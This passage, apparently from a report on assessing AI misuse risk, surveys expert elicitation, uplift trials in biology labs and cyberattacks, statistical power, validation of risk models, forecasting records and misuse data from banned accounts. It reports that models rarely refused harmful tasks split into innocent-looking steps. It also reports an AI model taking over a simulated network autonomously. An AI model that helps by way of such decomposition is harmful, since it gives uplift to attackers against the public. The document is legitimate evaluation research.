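The simplest way to combine a panel's best guesses is to take the mean, but one extreme answer can distort it, as the starfish panel showed. The median, or middle answer, resists extremes, but one different answer can move it a long way when a small panel is divided. For the hardest task in the pilot, the final estimates were 38, 38, 70, 70 and 75 percent, with a median of 70 and a mean of 58. If another sceptic answering 38 had replaced the expert who answered 75, the median would have dropped to 38 and the mean only to 51.

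Hemming and colleagues advise against removing outliers unless they are clearly impossible. The discussion should reveal whether an extreme answer comes from a typing error, a misreading or knowledge that the other experts lack. Once the errors are removed, the mean is usually the better choice for calculating expected harm, because it gives some weight to an expert who fears a much worse outcome.

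Combining the ranges takes more care. Suppose one expert gives a range of 35 to 45 percent and another gives 60 to 80. Averaging the low ends and the high ends gives 47.5 to 62.5 percent, most of which neither expert considers plausible. Fitting a curve to each expert's answer and pooling the curves instead preserves their disagreement. Murray and colleagues do this by drawing all their values from one randomly chosen expert at a time. Hemming and colleagues use the simpler averages but acknowledge that these did poorly in large studies covering 73 expert panels.

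The mean weights every expert equally. Cooke's classical method instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. For invoice fraud, a bank's unpublished records could supply such questions, such as what share of reported losses it recovered last year. But few known answers exist about the effects of a new AI system, and someone who knows the recovery rate may have no special insight into chatbots. If the weights are based on only a handful of questions, an expert could also get a high weight by luck.

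Whichever method the assessor chooses, Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing every expert's final estimates alongside the combined figure. It also helps to give the experts' reasons and to calculate a separate result from each camp's estimates. In the pilot, the sceptics estimated that an AI system able to solve the hardest task would make success at the malware step about 1.5 times as likely as without AI, while the other group estimated about 2.9 times. If a developer would add safeguards for any increase above a fifth, both estimates would lead it to add them. If it would add them only when the likelihood at least doubled, the decision depends on which camp is right, and the next study should test whether skill at security puzzles carries over to real malware development.

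## Measuring steps in trials with people

The experts in the malware pilot disagreed about what a criminal could do with an AI system that is good at security puzzles. An uplift trial can settle some such questions by comparing what people manage to do with and without the system. Testing the system alone can't settle them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company's open-weight model scored 48.5 percent on a molecular biology test, compared with a reference score of 33 percent for human experts. But the company warns that such a score doesn't establish whether the model would improve anyone's work in a laboratory.

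### How a trial works

Suppose an assessor wants to measure how much a chatbot helps with the written approach in the invoice fraud. The assessor recruits 130 office workers and gives a random half of them the chatbot. Everyone gets a search engine, a folder of sample invoices and two hours to write a payment request from an invented supplier. Accounts staff who have agreed to help then read the requests, mixed in with genuine ones, and mark the ones they would believe. Writing the request is a *proxy task*, a harmless task that stands in for the harmful one because it seems to need similar skills.

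Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. If people chose their own group, the chatbot group might fill up with those who already write well with chatbots. Comparing the same people before and after they get the AI can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the extra time. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a trial in which 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on hacking tasks with a search engine and then another hour with Meta's Llama 3 model as well. By the second hour, they had already practiced for an hour and may have been tired.

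The people who score the work should not know which group produced it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually careful way of ensuring this in a laboratory trial with 153 novices. Participants worked under pseudonyms, and two couriers who took no part in the measurements mixed the groups' samples together before anyone tested them. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, though, because no placebo exists for one. Some may try harder because they have one, or lose heart because they don't.

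Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone. If it does as well alone as it does with a person, the person may just be passing on its answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that AI models working alone often beat the novices using them. A trial with only two groups would have missed this and understated what a more skilful user could get from the same models.

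### Ratios from small groups

The uplift ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, is infinite when nobody in the unaided group succeeds. This can easily happen by chance in a small trial. For example, a trial might find that none of ten people succeed without AI and three of ten succeed with it. If AI made no difference and the same three people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still put all three in the AI group about one time in ten. A group of ten with a true success rate of 26 percent would have no successes about one time in twenty. An infinite ratio from a small trial is therefore mainly a reason to run a larger trial.

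The ratio is also unstable when the unaided score is close to zero. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core set of tasks, a ratio of 0.79. If two more people with AI had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no uplift"

A result is statistically *significant* if chance alone would rarely produce it when AI made no difference. "Rarely" usually means less than 5 percent of the time. The *power* of a trial is its chance of getting a significant result when AI does make a difference of a given size. A trial with low power will usually fail to detect a difference of that size.

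A trial's statistical power depends on how common success is as well as on the number of participants. In the earlier invoice fraud example, AI raised the chance that a written approach works from 30 to 60 percent. A trial needs about 65 people per group to have a 95 percent chance of detecting that increase. The chance that the whole fraud succeeds rose from 1.07 to 3.47 percent, and a trial would need about 1,000 people per group to detect that as reliably. The smaller sample is a practical reason to test individual steps, even though the chance of success rose by a larger proportion for the whole fraud.

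Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8 percent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it. In the trial, 6.6 percent completed them without AI and 5.2 percent with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The *confidence interval*, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is more informative here. For the core tasks, the 95 percent interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without AI or more than doubling it, but not with a fivefold increase.

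To claim that a system adds little, an assessor should decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then show that the true effect is probably smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this method, called an *equivalence test*, and give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. The laboratory result is reassuring by that standard. But a limit of 5 is generous, since even the invoice fraud, which AI made 3.2 times as likely to succeed, would fall below it. With a limit of 2, the laboratory trial would not settle whether the effect is too small to matter.

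Researchers disagree about how strict the statistical tests should be. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95 percent power and lenient corrections for testing many outcomes at once, because overlooking a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a significance cutoff of 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent for new causal claims. That would raise the number of participants needed for the written-approach trial from 65 to about 100 per group. If a trial can't recruit more people, a stricter cutoff makes it more likely to miss a real effect. A strict cutoff suits a scientific claim that others will build on, but the lenient approach seems better for deciding whether to investigate a system further.

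### Trials of computer work

The first trials were small and found little effect from AI. In 2024 RAND compared 15 teams that planned biological attacks with or without AI, using models from the summer of 2023. The AI teams' plans scored 0.94 times as high as the other teams' plans. OpenAI tested GPT-4 the same year with 50 experts and 50 students, and Vaccaro and colleagues put the ratio in that trial at 1.15. Neither difference was significant. Their list of past trials also shows that the ratio can vary between trials of the same model. Anthropic reported a significant ratio of 2.1 for a planning task when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a later trial of the same model on the same kind of task gave 1.5, which was not significant.

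Later studies found clearer effects. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied low-skill hackers, who tend to rely on code written by others. In their trial, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight cyberattack tasks, some with AI-written code and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95 percent interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

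A second analysis by Che and colleagues was not significant. It estimated a 59 percent chance (interval 46 to 72 percent) that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 50 percent would mean no difference. It compared results task by task, so it had only eight data points. The two estimates are in the same direction, and the second analysis is weak evidence against the first.

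Weaker participants appeared to benefit most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 percent of their gap to the top performers. The code may not explain all of this improvement, because people who happen to do badly on one task tend to do better on the next, whatever help they get. The trial also measured the value of having the code, but a novice using a chatbot first has to ask for the right thing and get past refusals. Che and colleagues found, however, that models rarely refused when a harmful task was presented as a series of innocent-looking steps.

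The biology study by Zhang and colleagues measured the largest effect of these trials. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. However, the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices.

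The 4.16 figure is probably a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. It is unlikely to be a ratio of accuracies because the largest improvement Zhang and colleagues mention on any single set of problems was about fourfold, and an average of the sets could not be higher than that. If so, an assessor who multiplied a step's probability by 4.16 would overstate the uplift. For someone who gets 20 percent of answers right, multiplying the odds by 4.16 raises accuracy to 51 percent, which is only about two and a half times as high.

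The study was also not fully randomized. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and chose whichever set of problems had the fewest completed answers. A few people found some of the questions online. These flaws are unlikely to explain such a large difference, but they make its exact size less certain.

### Trials in the laboratory

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* contrasts that result with the much weaker findings from physical laboratories and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with hands-on work.

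In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience a harmless three-day procedure to carry out. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. When the researchers tested the final samples, they found that three people with AI and two without it had made the intended product. The AI group did better on all three measures, but chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about one time in four.

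Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift trials shouldn't aim for statistical significance. They argue that people vary too much, and that a detailed record of where and why participants go wrong is more useful. For example, in an earlier version of their setup, an AI that could see and speak confidently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. This is a useful finding from a handful of people, but a developer with a rule about how much uplift is acceptable still needs to estimate the amount, which can't be done from a description of mistakes.

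The trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, novices attended four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they were taught only safety and how to use AI. One group had internet access with AI tools blocked, while the other had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety filters. Three of the five tasks formed the core set.

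| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | Narrowly not significant |
| Estimate for a typical task of this kind | | | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

The last row comes from a statistical model that pools all five tasks, which Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing how few people had finished. It puts the probability that AI helps at about 86 percent. (The two upper limits of 2.62 match by coincidence.)

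The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the steps, all but the final step of one task. People with AI were more likely to start a task and tended to get further before stopping, and they completed the cell culture task about six days sooner.

The count of 21 out of 22 is less decisive than it looks because the 22 results are far from independent. Someone who gives up at the third step of a task is missing from every later step, so an early lead carries forward. A separate analysis of how far people got in each task gave probabilities between 81 and 96 percent that AI helped. That is fair evidence of some benefit, but it doesn't show how many more people would eventually finish.

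The risk models in earlier sections need the chance of success at each step given success at the previous ones. Calculating this only from the people who reached each step can also mislead an assessor about AI's effect, because AI can change who gets that far. Suppose 100 people work without AI, 20 of them complete the first step, and 10 of those complete the second. Of another 100 people working with AI, 40 complete the first step and 12 of those complete the second. The success rate at the second step is 50 percent without AI and 30 percent with it, but AI may not have reduced anyone's chance of completing that step. It may have helped less skilled people complete the first step, so that the groups attempting the second are no longer comparable.

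One remedy is to let everyone attempt every step. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the procedure into independent segments, so that a person who fails one can start the next with materials that the researchers supply. They also recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, to leave room for improvement. But as the larger trial shows, a trial can't measure much if the task is so hard that few people complete it even with AI.

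### Amazon's test of attack plans

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* draws on an Amazon study in which 527 participants wrote plans for attacks but carried out no part of them. The framework sets rules in advance for who may take part, what the plans must cover, and how large a difference counts as "material uplift".

**Participants.** For three of the four kinds of weapon, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant science but could not have a degree in it. Nuclear scenarios had no minimum. The reasoning is that people with no training couldn't act on good advice, and experts may not need it. Excluding experts keeps the question clear, but the study then can't detect uplift for the people who may be closest to succeeding.

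**Stages.** The researchers assigned the weapon and the target, so the study doesn't show whether AI helps people choose either. Participants planned the later stages, from obtaining resources to using the weapon and avoiding being stopped.

One group planned without AI, another planned with it from the start, and a third planned without AI on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. Comparing the groups separates AI's effect on creating a plan from its effect on improving one. In at least one domain, the two effects were significant and went in opposite directions.

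Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed, and more experts joined when the scores differed widely. All the experts judged each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, and an assessor needs to define conditional probabilities the same way.

Uplift counted as material only if at least one measure improved significantly, and by at least a tenth of its scale, both when people created plans and when they revised them. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet the expert reviewers rated the instructions in 19 to 69 percent of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level, depending on the domain. All four domains were well above the framework's threshold of 10 percent.

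These results are compatible because they measure different things. The expert-level rating describes the quality of the instructions, while uplift is the difference between what people can do with the AI and what similar people can do with a search engine. If the search engine leads to equally good instructions, the AI adds nothing to the plan. Good instructions for one stage also don't repair a weak plan for another. The framework paper concludes that expert-level instruction is now a basic ability of such models, and can't be used to distinguish the domains where they add risk from those where they don't.

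The test for material uplift is also much harder to pass. If each of the two comparisons had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and they were independent, both would detect it only 64 percent of the time. The rule about a tenth of the scale requires an increase of 10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, which makes it nearly impossible for rare successes to count. A trial can therefore find no material uplift despite a sizeable proportional increase. The rise from 1.07 to 3.47 percent in the invoice fraud would not be material, even though it more than triples the number of victims.

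The comparison of first and revised plans has the same weakness as Meta's trial. People who revised their plans had both the AI and an extra four hours, and no group revised without AI. Some of the improvement could have come from having more time to revise. A group that spent the second day revising with only a search engine would have controlled for this.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people find hard to put into words, such as how firmly to press or when something looks wrong. If laboratory work depends on it, a novice may be unable to follow even perfect written instructions from a chatbot.

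In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that hands-on skill is the main thing missing from assessments of AI and biological weapons. She says biologists, like plumbers and surgeons, learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly. Her example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had an estimated $1 billion and trained specialists but harmed nobody when it tried to spread anthrax. She expects the need for this experience to become less of a barrier as laboratory robots improve. A reader who has worked with DNA replied that she exaggerates, because basic coordination and first-year chemistry are enough for most of the work. The reader also called the cult exceptionally incompetent.

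Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry for a bomb, and argue that language models can describe in words most of what such a project needs to succeed. Three AI models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance on a dangerous laboratory procedure in conversation.

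Each side chose a case that supports its view. One group's failure and one man's success are weak evidence of how often others would succeed. The conversations are better evidence about the models, but nobody tried to follow the guidance, so we can't tell from them whether a novice would have succeeded.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best available evidence on whether novices can learn lab work from text alone or need a mentor, and it doesn't completely support either view. They had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it with no teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model, which suggests that people needed to see the work done. This counts against the idea that text is enough, but also against the idea that a novice needs a mentor, since anyone can watch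 a video.

The tasks that few people finished are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they appear. In one of them, the AI models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first orders sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to order the right things. The mistake was in ordinary written knowledge, so a better model could correct it without teaching anyone hands-on skills.

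An assessor only needs to find out what stopped people at each step in trials, not settle the dispute for all of biology. A better model may quickly remove the obstacle if people didn't know what to do, but if they knew and couldn't do it, progress probably depends more on practice, video feedback and robots.

### Proxy tasks, motivation and old models

Even a perfect trial measures uplift only on the task it sets. Payment requests from an invented supplier may fairly represent what a fraudster would write, but they can't show whether companies would pay. The volunteers also don't have to deceive anyone who might call the police.

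Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing proxies by formula. Experts would rate the proxy and the dangerous task on 18 features, such as the expertise and materials required, and the similarity of the two sets of ratings would predict whether uplift on one task carries over to the other. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88 percent chance that the proxy is valid. However, they chose the formula's settings only for illustration, and the same settings would give a proxy with zero similarity a 68 percent chance. Real settings would have to come from pairs of tasks on which researchers had measured uplift. Nobody can measure uplift on the most dangerous tasks, so researchers would have to check the method on safer pairs and hope that it extends to the dangerous ones.

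Other differences between a trial and a real attempt can push the result either way:

- **Resources.** Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and left out obtaining materials and setting it up. The results apply to the middle of a pathway, and say nothing about the steps before it.
- **Time.** Participants couldn't study at home, and everything stopped after eight weeks. With a longer trial, the AI group's lead on intermediate steps might have turned into more completions, or the other group might have caught up.
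- **Motivation.** Most of those who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for doing well. That gave them little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist.
- **Skill with AI.** In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Yet people who used AI more did no better on the cell culture task, so more practice might not have helped much.

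The models are the hardest part of a trial to keep current. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to an account by one of its authors published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models tested were at least six months old, and participants had used them as chatbots. The trial therefore can't show what a novice could do with a current agent that plans the work, orders the materials and checks each result.

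The results for the group without AI stay useful longer than those for the group with AI. According to METR, specialists had disagreed widely about what an unaided novice could do in a laboratory, and the trial gave them a measured baseline. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the group without AI would complete the core tasks, almost twice the actual figure. An assessor can keep using the actual figure in a risk model as AI changes, as long as the actor and the laboratory are similar.

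Nobody has yet run a comparable trial with experts, or with teams trying to make something new. METR regards such trials as essential but much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define without an established procedure. In the meantime, it proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. A developer could then release a model based on the cheaper tests and tighten its safeguards if the next trial found a problem. That works for a model on the developer's own servers, but an open-weight model would need the trial before release.

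## Checking whether an assessment is right

A trial can test one step of a plan, but nobody can ask volunteers to commit a real fraud or attack to see whether the combined estimate for all the steps is right. Assessors have to use indirect checks, which differ greatly in strength. The weakest check is looking for contradictions within the assessment. Having an outsider review it is better, and comparing it with an estimate from a different method is better still. The most convincing check is to predict something and see whether it happens.

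### Contradictions within the assessment

An assessor can check estimates by calculating something they imply but nobody estimated directly. Murray and colleagues calculated the criminals' income in their model of ransomware attacks on small companies. They had assumed that a gang of ten makes 200 attempts a year, that 6.4 percent of these succeed technically, and that each technical success brings in an average of $165,000, allowing for the many victims who refuse to pay. The gang would then collect about $2.1 million a year, or a believable $210,000 per member before costs. If someone had mistyped the success rate as 64 percent, each member would have earned $2.1 million, and the mistake would have been obvious.

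The same figures do less well when checked against past cases. They imply about 13 technical successes a year for the gang, or 1.3 per member, whereas the cases that Murray and colleagues collected suggest three or four per person. The gap arose because they settled on 200 attempts, after estimating 150 from the amount of work ten people could manage, 350 from the past cases, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. The two higher estimates also assumed that 10 percent of attempts succeed, but multiplying the success rates of the steps gives only 6.4 percent. The low result may still be right, because the past cases include convicted criminals and the most prolific gang of the time, who were probably more successful than average. An assessor should still explain a gap like this.

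Some consistency checks can't fail, so passing them isn't evidence that an assessment is right. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides $500 billion of annual cybercrime among ten kinds of attack, and the ten amounts add up to exactly $500 billion because the authors, as they acknowledge, chose them to. Other checks can fail but test very little. Murray and colleagues gave their simulated experts the same AI systems' results on two similar benchmarks, and the resulting estimates of uplift never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points. Simulated experts could be just as consistent if they were wrong about how criminals work.

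### Planting errors for a reviewer to find

An outside reviewer can catch mistakes that don't contradict anything else in the assessment. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in the ransomware model, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert.

| Step | Original best guess | Planted value | The reviewer's response |
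|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The expert challenged all three, and Murray and colleagues concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks.

One reviewer catching three false estimates is weak evidence that review reliably finds them. Someone who notices only 37 percent of such errors would still catch all three about one time in twenty. This reviewer also knew that some values might be false, which would make anyone more suspicious than usual. A reviewer who objected to every estimate would also have caught all three, and readers can't tell how many of the nine genuine estimates he challenged because the published log covers only the three altered steps.

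The planted errors were also large. Two were too high and one was too low, so they partly offset each other, but together they would still have lowered the attack's overall chance of success from 6.4 to 3.9 percent. A reviewer is much less likely to notice if the estimate for every step is slightly too low. This reviewer also saw the team's numbers before giving his own, so the planted 85 percent may have influenced his suggestion of 60.

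A more informative experiment would use several reviewers who didn't know about the planted errors, include small errors as well as large ones, and count false alarms. It would also ask reviewers for their own estimates before showing them the team's. The results matter because the nine cyber models depend heavily on individual reviewers. According to Murray and colleagues, one expert reviewed each model's estimates for the case without AI, and a single expert checked all the language model's estimates of AI's effect.

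Reviewers also cannot make up for missing data. Murray and colleagues ended their reasons for each of the three steps, in both the genuine and the falsified versions, with a warning that the source material was weak. An expert who agrees with such an estimate may be relying on the same general impression as the people who made it.

### Two estimates of one success rate

Estimates that use different evidence are less likely to share a mistake. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives two estimates of the chance that a criminal group manages to take over a large company's network. Multiplying the chances of success in each phase gave 0.084. The other estimate, 0.60, came from the simulated 32-step attack, which Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 runs. The paper describes both as estimates of the same quantity and leaves the reason for the roughly sevenfold difference as an open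 question.

The phase values and the 0.60 estimate different quantities. The phase values, from the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, describe criminals working without AI, while the 0.60 describes an AI system attacking a simulated network by itself. Part of the gap could therefore be uplift, and part could come from real companies being harder to attack than the simulation. The attacks also have different goals, a ransom for the criminals and control of the network for the AI system.

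The figures are also less exact than they look. With 6 successes in 10 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, and Mythos Preview had succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs in an earlier evaluation. The gap may also be understated, because the list of phases leaves out two steps from the original model, exploring the network and keeping a channel open for instructions. Including them lowers 0.084 to 0.064 and widens the gap to more than ninefold.

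Comparing two estimates that both assume no AI would be a fairer test of multiplying steps, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contains two such estimates. In its table of harm without AI, it assumes that 50 percent of such attacks succeed, about six times the 8.4 percent implied by the phases. But the authors chose the 50 percent, along with the table's other entries, to make the total come to $500 billion, so the disagreement doesn't show which figure is wrong.

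How much the gap matters depends on which harm the assessor is estimating. With a success rate of 0.60, the paper estimates that AI adds $18 billion a year in harm from attacks on large companies. Using 0.084 instead would reduce that to about $2.5 billion. The estimate for all kinds of cyberattack would fall proportionally much less, from about $68 billion to $52 billion, because most of that harm comes from phishing and other common crimes.

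Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several risk models for the same threat, as in climate science and the study of epidemics. They point out that two models can disagree widely about annual damage and still rank three possible safeguards in the same order, which may be enough for a decision. Weather forecasters combine models by weighting each according to how well it has predicted, but nobody has a comparable record for models of AI misuse. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share inputs. If *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* had borrowed its success rate for ransomware from Murray and colleagues and reached a similar total, the match would have been little evidence that either total was right.

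### Estimating the steps or the total

People also disagree about whether assessors should build estimates from steps. A commenter on SaferAI's article about the nine cyber models guessed that asking experts directly about annual damage would be more accurate. Experts who estimate the total can allow for anything they think important, such as software companies using AI to find flaws in their own products, or governments intervening once losses become very large. A model includes these factors only if someone adds them.

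The commenter was also unimpressed that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the steps. The organisers have made that choice for them, so the published result leaves out most of the uncertainty.

Jakub Kryś, one of the models' authors, replied that experts had told the team that narrow questions were easier to reason about. When experts estimate only a total, they may be picturing different attacks, and the organisers can't tell whether the experts disagree about the risk or are interpreting the question differently. A total also doesn't show which step to defend. He cited the textbook *Uncertain Judgments*, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that breaking a question into parts produces better estimates.

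Kryś conceded, though, that the studies are old and may not apply to AI misuse, and that any accuracy gained on the individual steps could be lost in combining them. He also had no good answer to the idea that experts who picture different attacks might produce a better average because together they cover more possibilities.

Small errors in the estimates for individual steps can compound when the estimates are multiplied. If a panel's estimate for each of ten steps is 10% too low, the product is only about a third of the true value (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Errors in both directions largely cancel out, so dividing a plan into steps works well when the errors are unrelated. It works badly when the errors are all in the same direction, which may well happen if the whole panel underestimates a new AI system.

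Someone who estimates the total directly makes the error only once. But people are bad at judging small probabilities, and a direct estimate could easily be wrong by more than a factor of three. So although the ten-step calculation shows how the stepwise method can fail, it doesn't show that the direct method would be more accurate.

Even good data on individual steps can leave it uncertain how much AI adds to the whole plan. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, but GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6. The average for Mythos Preview may come from its earlier evaluation, in which it finished 3 runs, still more than GPT-5.5. A system that usually stalls near the end can have the same average as one that either fails early or finishes.

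Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were also sceptical of very detailed models. They thought that where data are scarce or biased, extra detail may only make a result look more accurate than it is.

An experiment could settle part of this dispute. A bank could ask half of a panel to estimate what share of false invoices get paid, ask the other half to estimate each step, and compare both answers with its own unpublished records. Repeating this for a dozen kinds of fraud would show which method is more accurate, at least for common crimes. Kryś said that SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to correct the stepwise ones, but that it had lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Until someone runs such a comparison, there is a good case for using steps to find where AI helps, but a much weaker one for trusting the product of the step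 estimates over an expert's direct estimate of the total.

### Forecasts that somebody can check

Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so the best test of an assessment is a prediction made in advance. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

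Most of the panel also expected AI to reach that level after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another level in the survey, on long written questions about biological threats.

The panel was wrong by more than five years about when AI would pass the virology test. The experts could still have been right about the consequences, but they presumably estimated the risk at 0.3 percent because they believed this ability was years away. By their own reasoning, the estimate should have been closer to 1.5 percent once o3 had passed the test.

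Another panel made the opposite mistake, overestimating how well novices would do with AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the eight-week laboratory trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the group with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16 percent, and virologists were furthest off, with 40 percent. The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking could change in another study.

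The first panel underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, and the second overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory, so an assessor can't correct both forecasts by assuming that experts always underestimate AI. Separate records of how accurate panels are about written tests, laboratory work and real crime would be more useful.

Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. Their median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, even though the trial was careful and its result surprising, because so much of the risk depends on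 things the trial didn't measure.

### Why rare catastrophes can't settle the matter

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a very poor way to check its probability. If the risk of an epidemic is 0.3 percent a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is 97 percent. If the risk is 1.5 percent a year, the chance is 86 percent. Ten years without an epidemic are thus only slightly better evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 250 years without one for that outcome to be 20 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one, and AI systems will change during that time.

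An epidemic wouldn't show which figure is right either. It would be five times as likely under the higher figure, but it could still happen under the lower one. It might also have nothing to do with AI, since the outbreaks in the survey by Parry and colleagues include laboratory accidents.

Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years still limits how high the risk without AI could be. Fifty years without an event, for example, would be hard to reconcile with a constant risk of much more than 6 percent a year, though this doesn't rule out any of the figures these panels debated.

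Estimates for frequent crimes are far easier to check. In the invoice fraud, the estimated chance of success was 1.07 percent without AI and 3.47 percent with it. A bank that followed 2,000 attempts would expect about 21 successes without AI and 69 with it, so one year's records could show which estimate was closer. Murray and colleagues say that if one of their models predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold, and consistently collected figures show no change, something in the model is probably wrong. A match is less conclusive, because a model that leaves out rare, very large thefts could fit the annual figures for years. A single theft of $5 billion would equal about 30 percent of all losses reported to the FBI in 2024.

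Jackson and colleagues describe why checking an assessment is hard. Sources differ widely in how they report incidents, especially in their estimates of damage. Lists of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether attackers used AI. And as criminals come to use AI routinely, data on crimes committed without it will become hard to find. An assessor may be able to check the total number of frauds but not how many of them AI caused.

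For catastrophic risks, the practical option is to test predictions about the parts. Parry and colleagues collected some that can be checked later. In their second survey, the median forecast was that 7 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the laboratory trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. A panel that does well on such questions deserves more trust on the next one. It may still be badly wrong about how many people would attempt an attack, because there is no trial to check that estimate against.

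### Anthropic's record of misuse

Records of misuse show which steps people use AI for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 actions to 482 techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK list, covering all 14 tactics the list had at the time.

People mostly used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to develop malicious software and 54 used it to move through a victim's network. In the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, attackers already succeed at preparing their tools 100 percent of the time without AI, so any benefit from this most common use has to appear elsewhere in the model.

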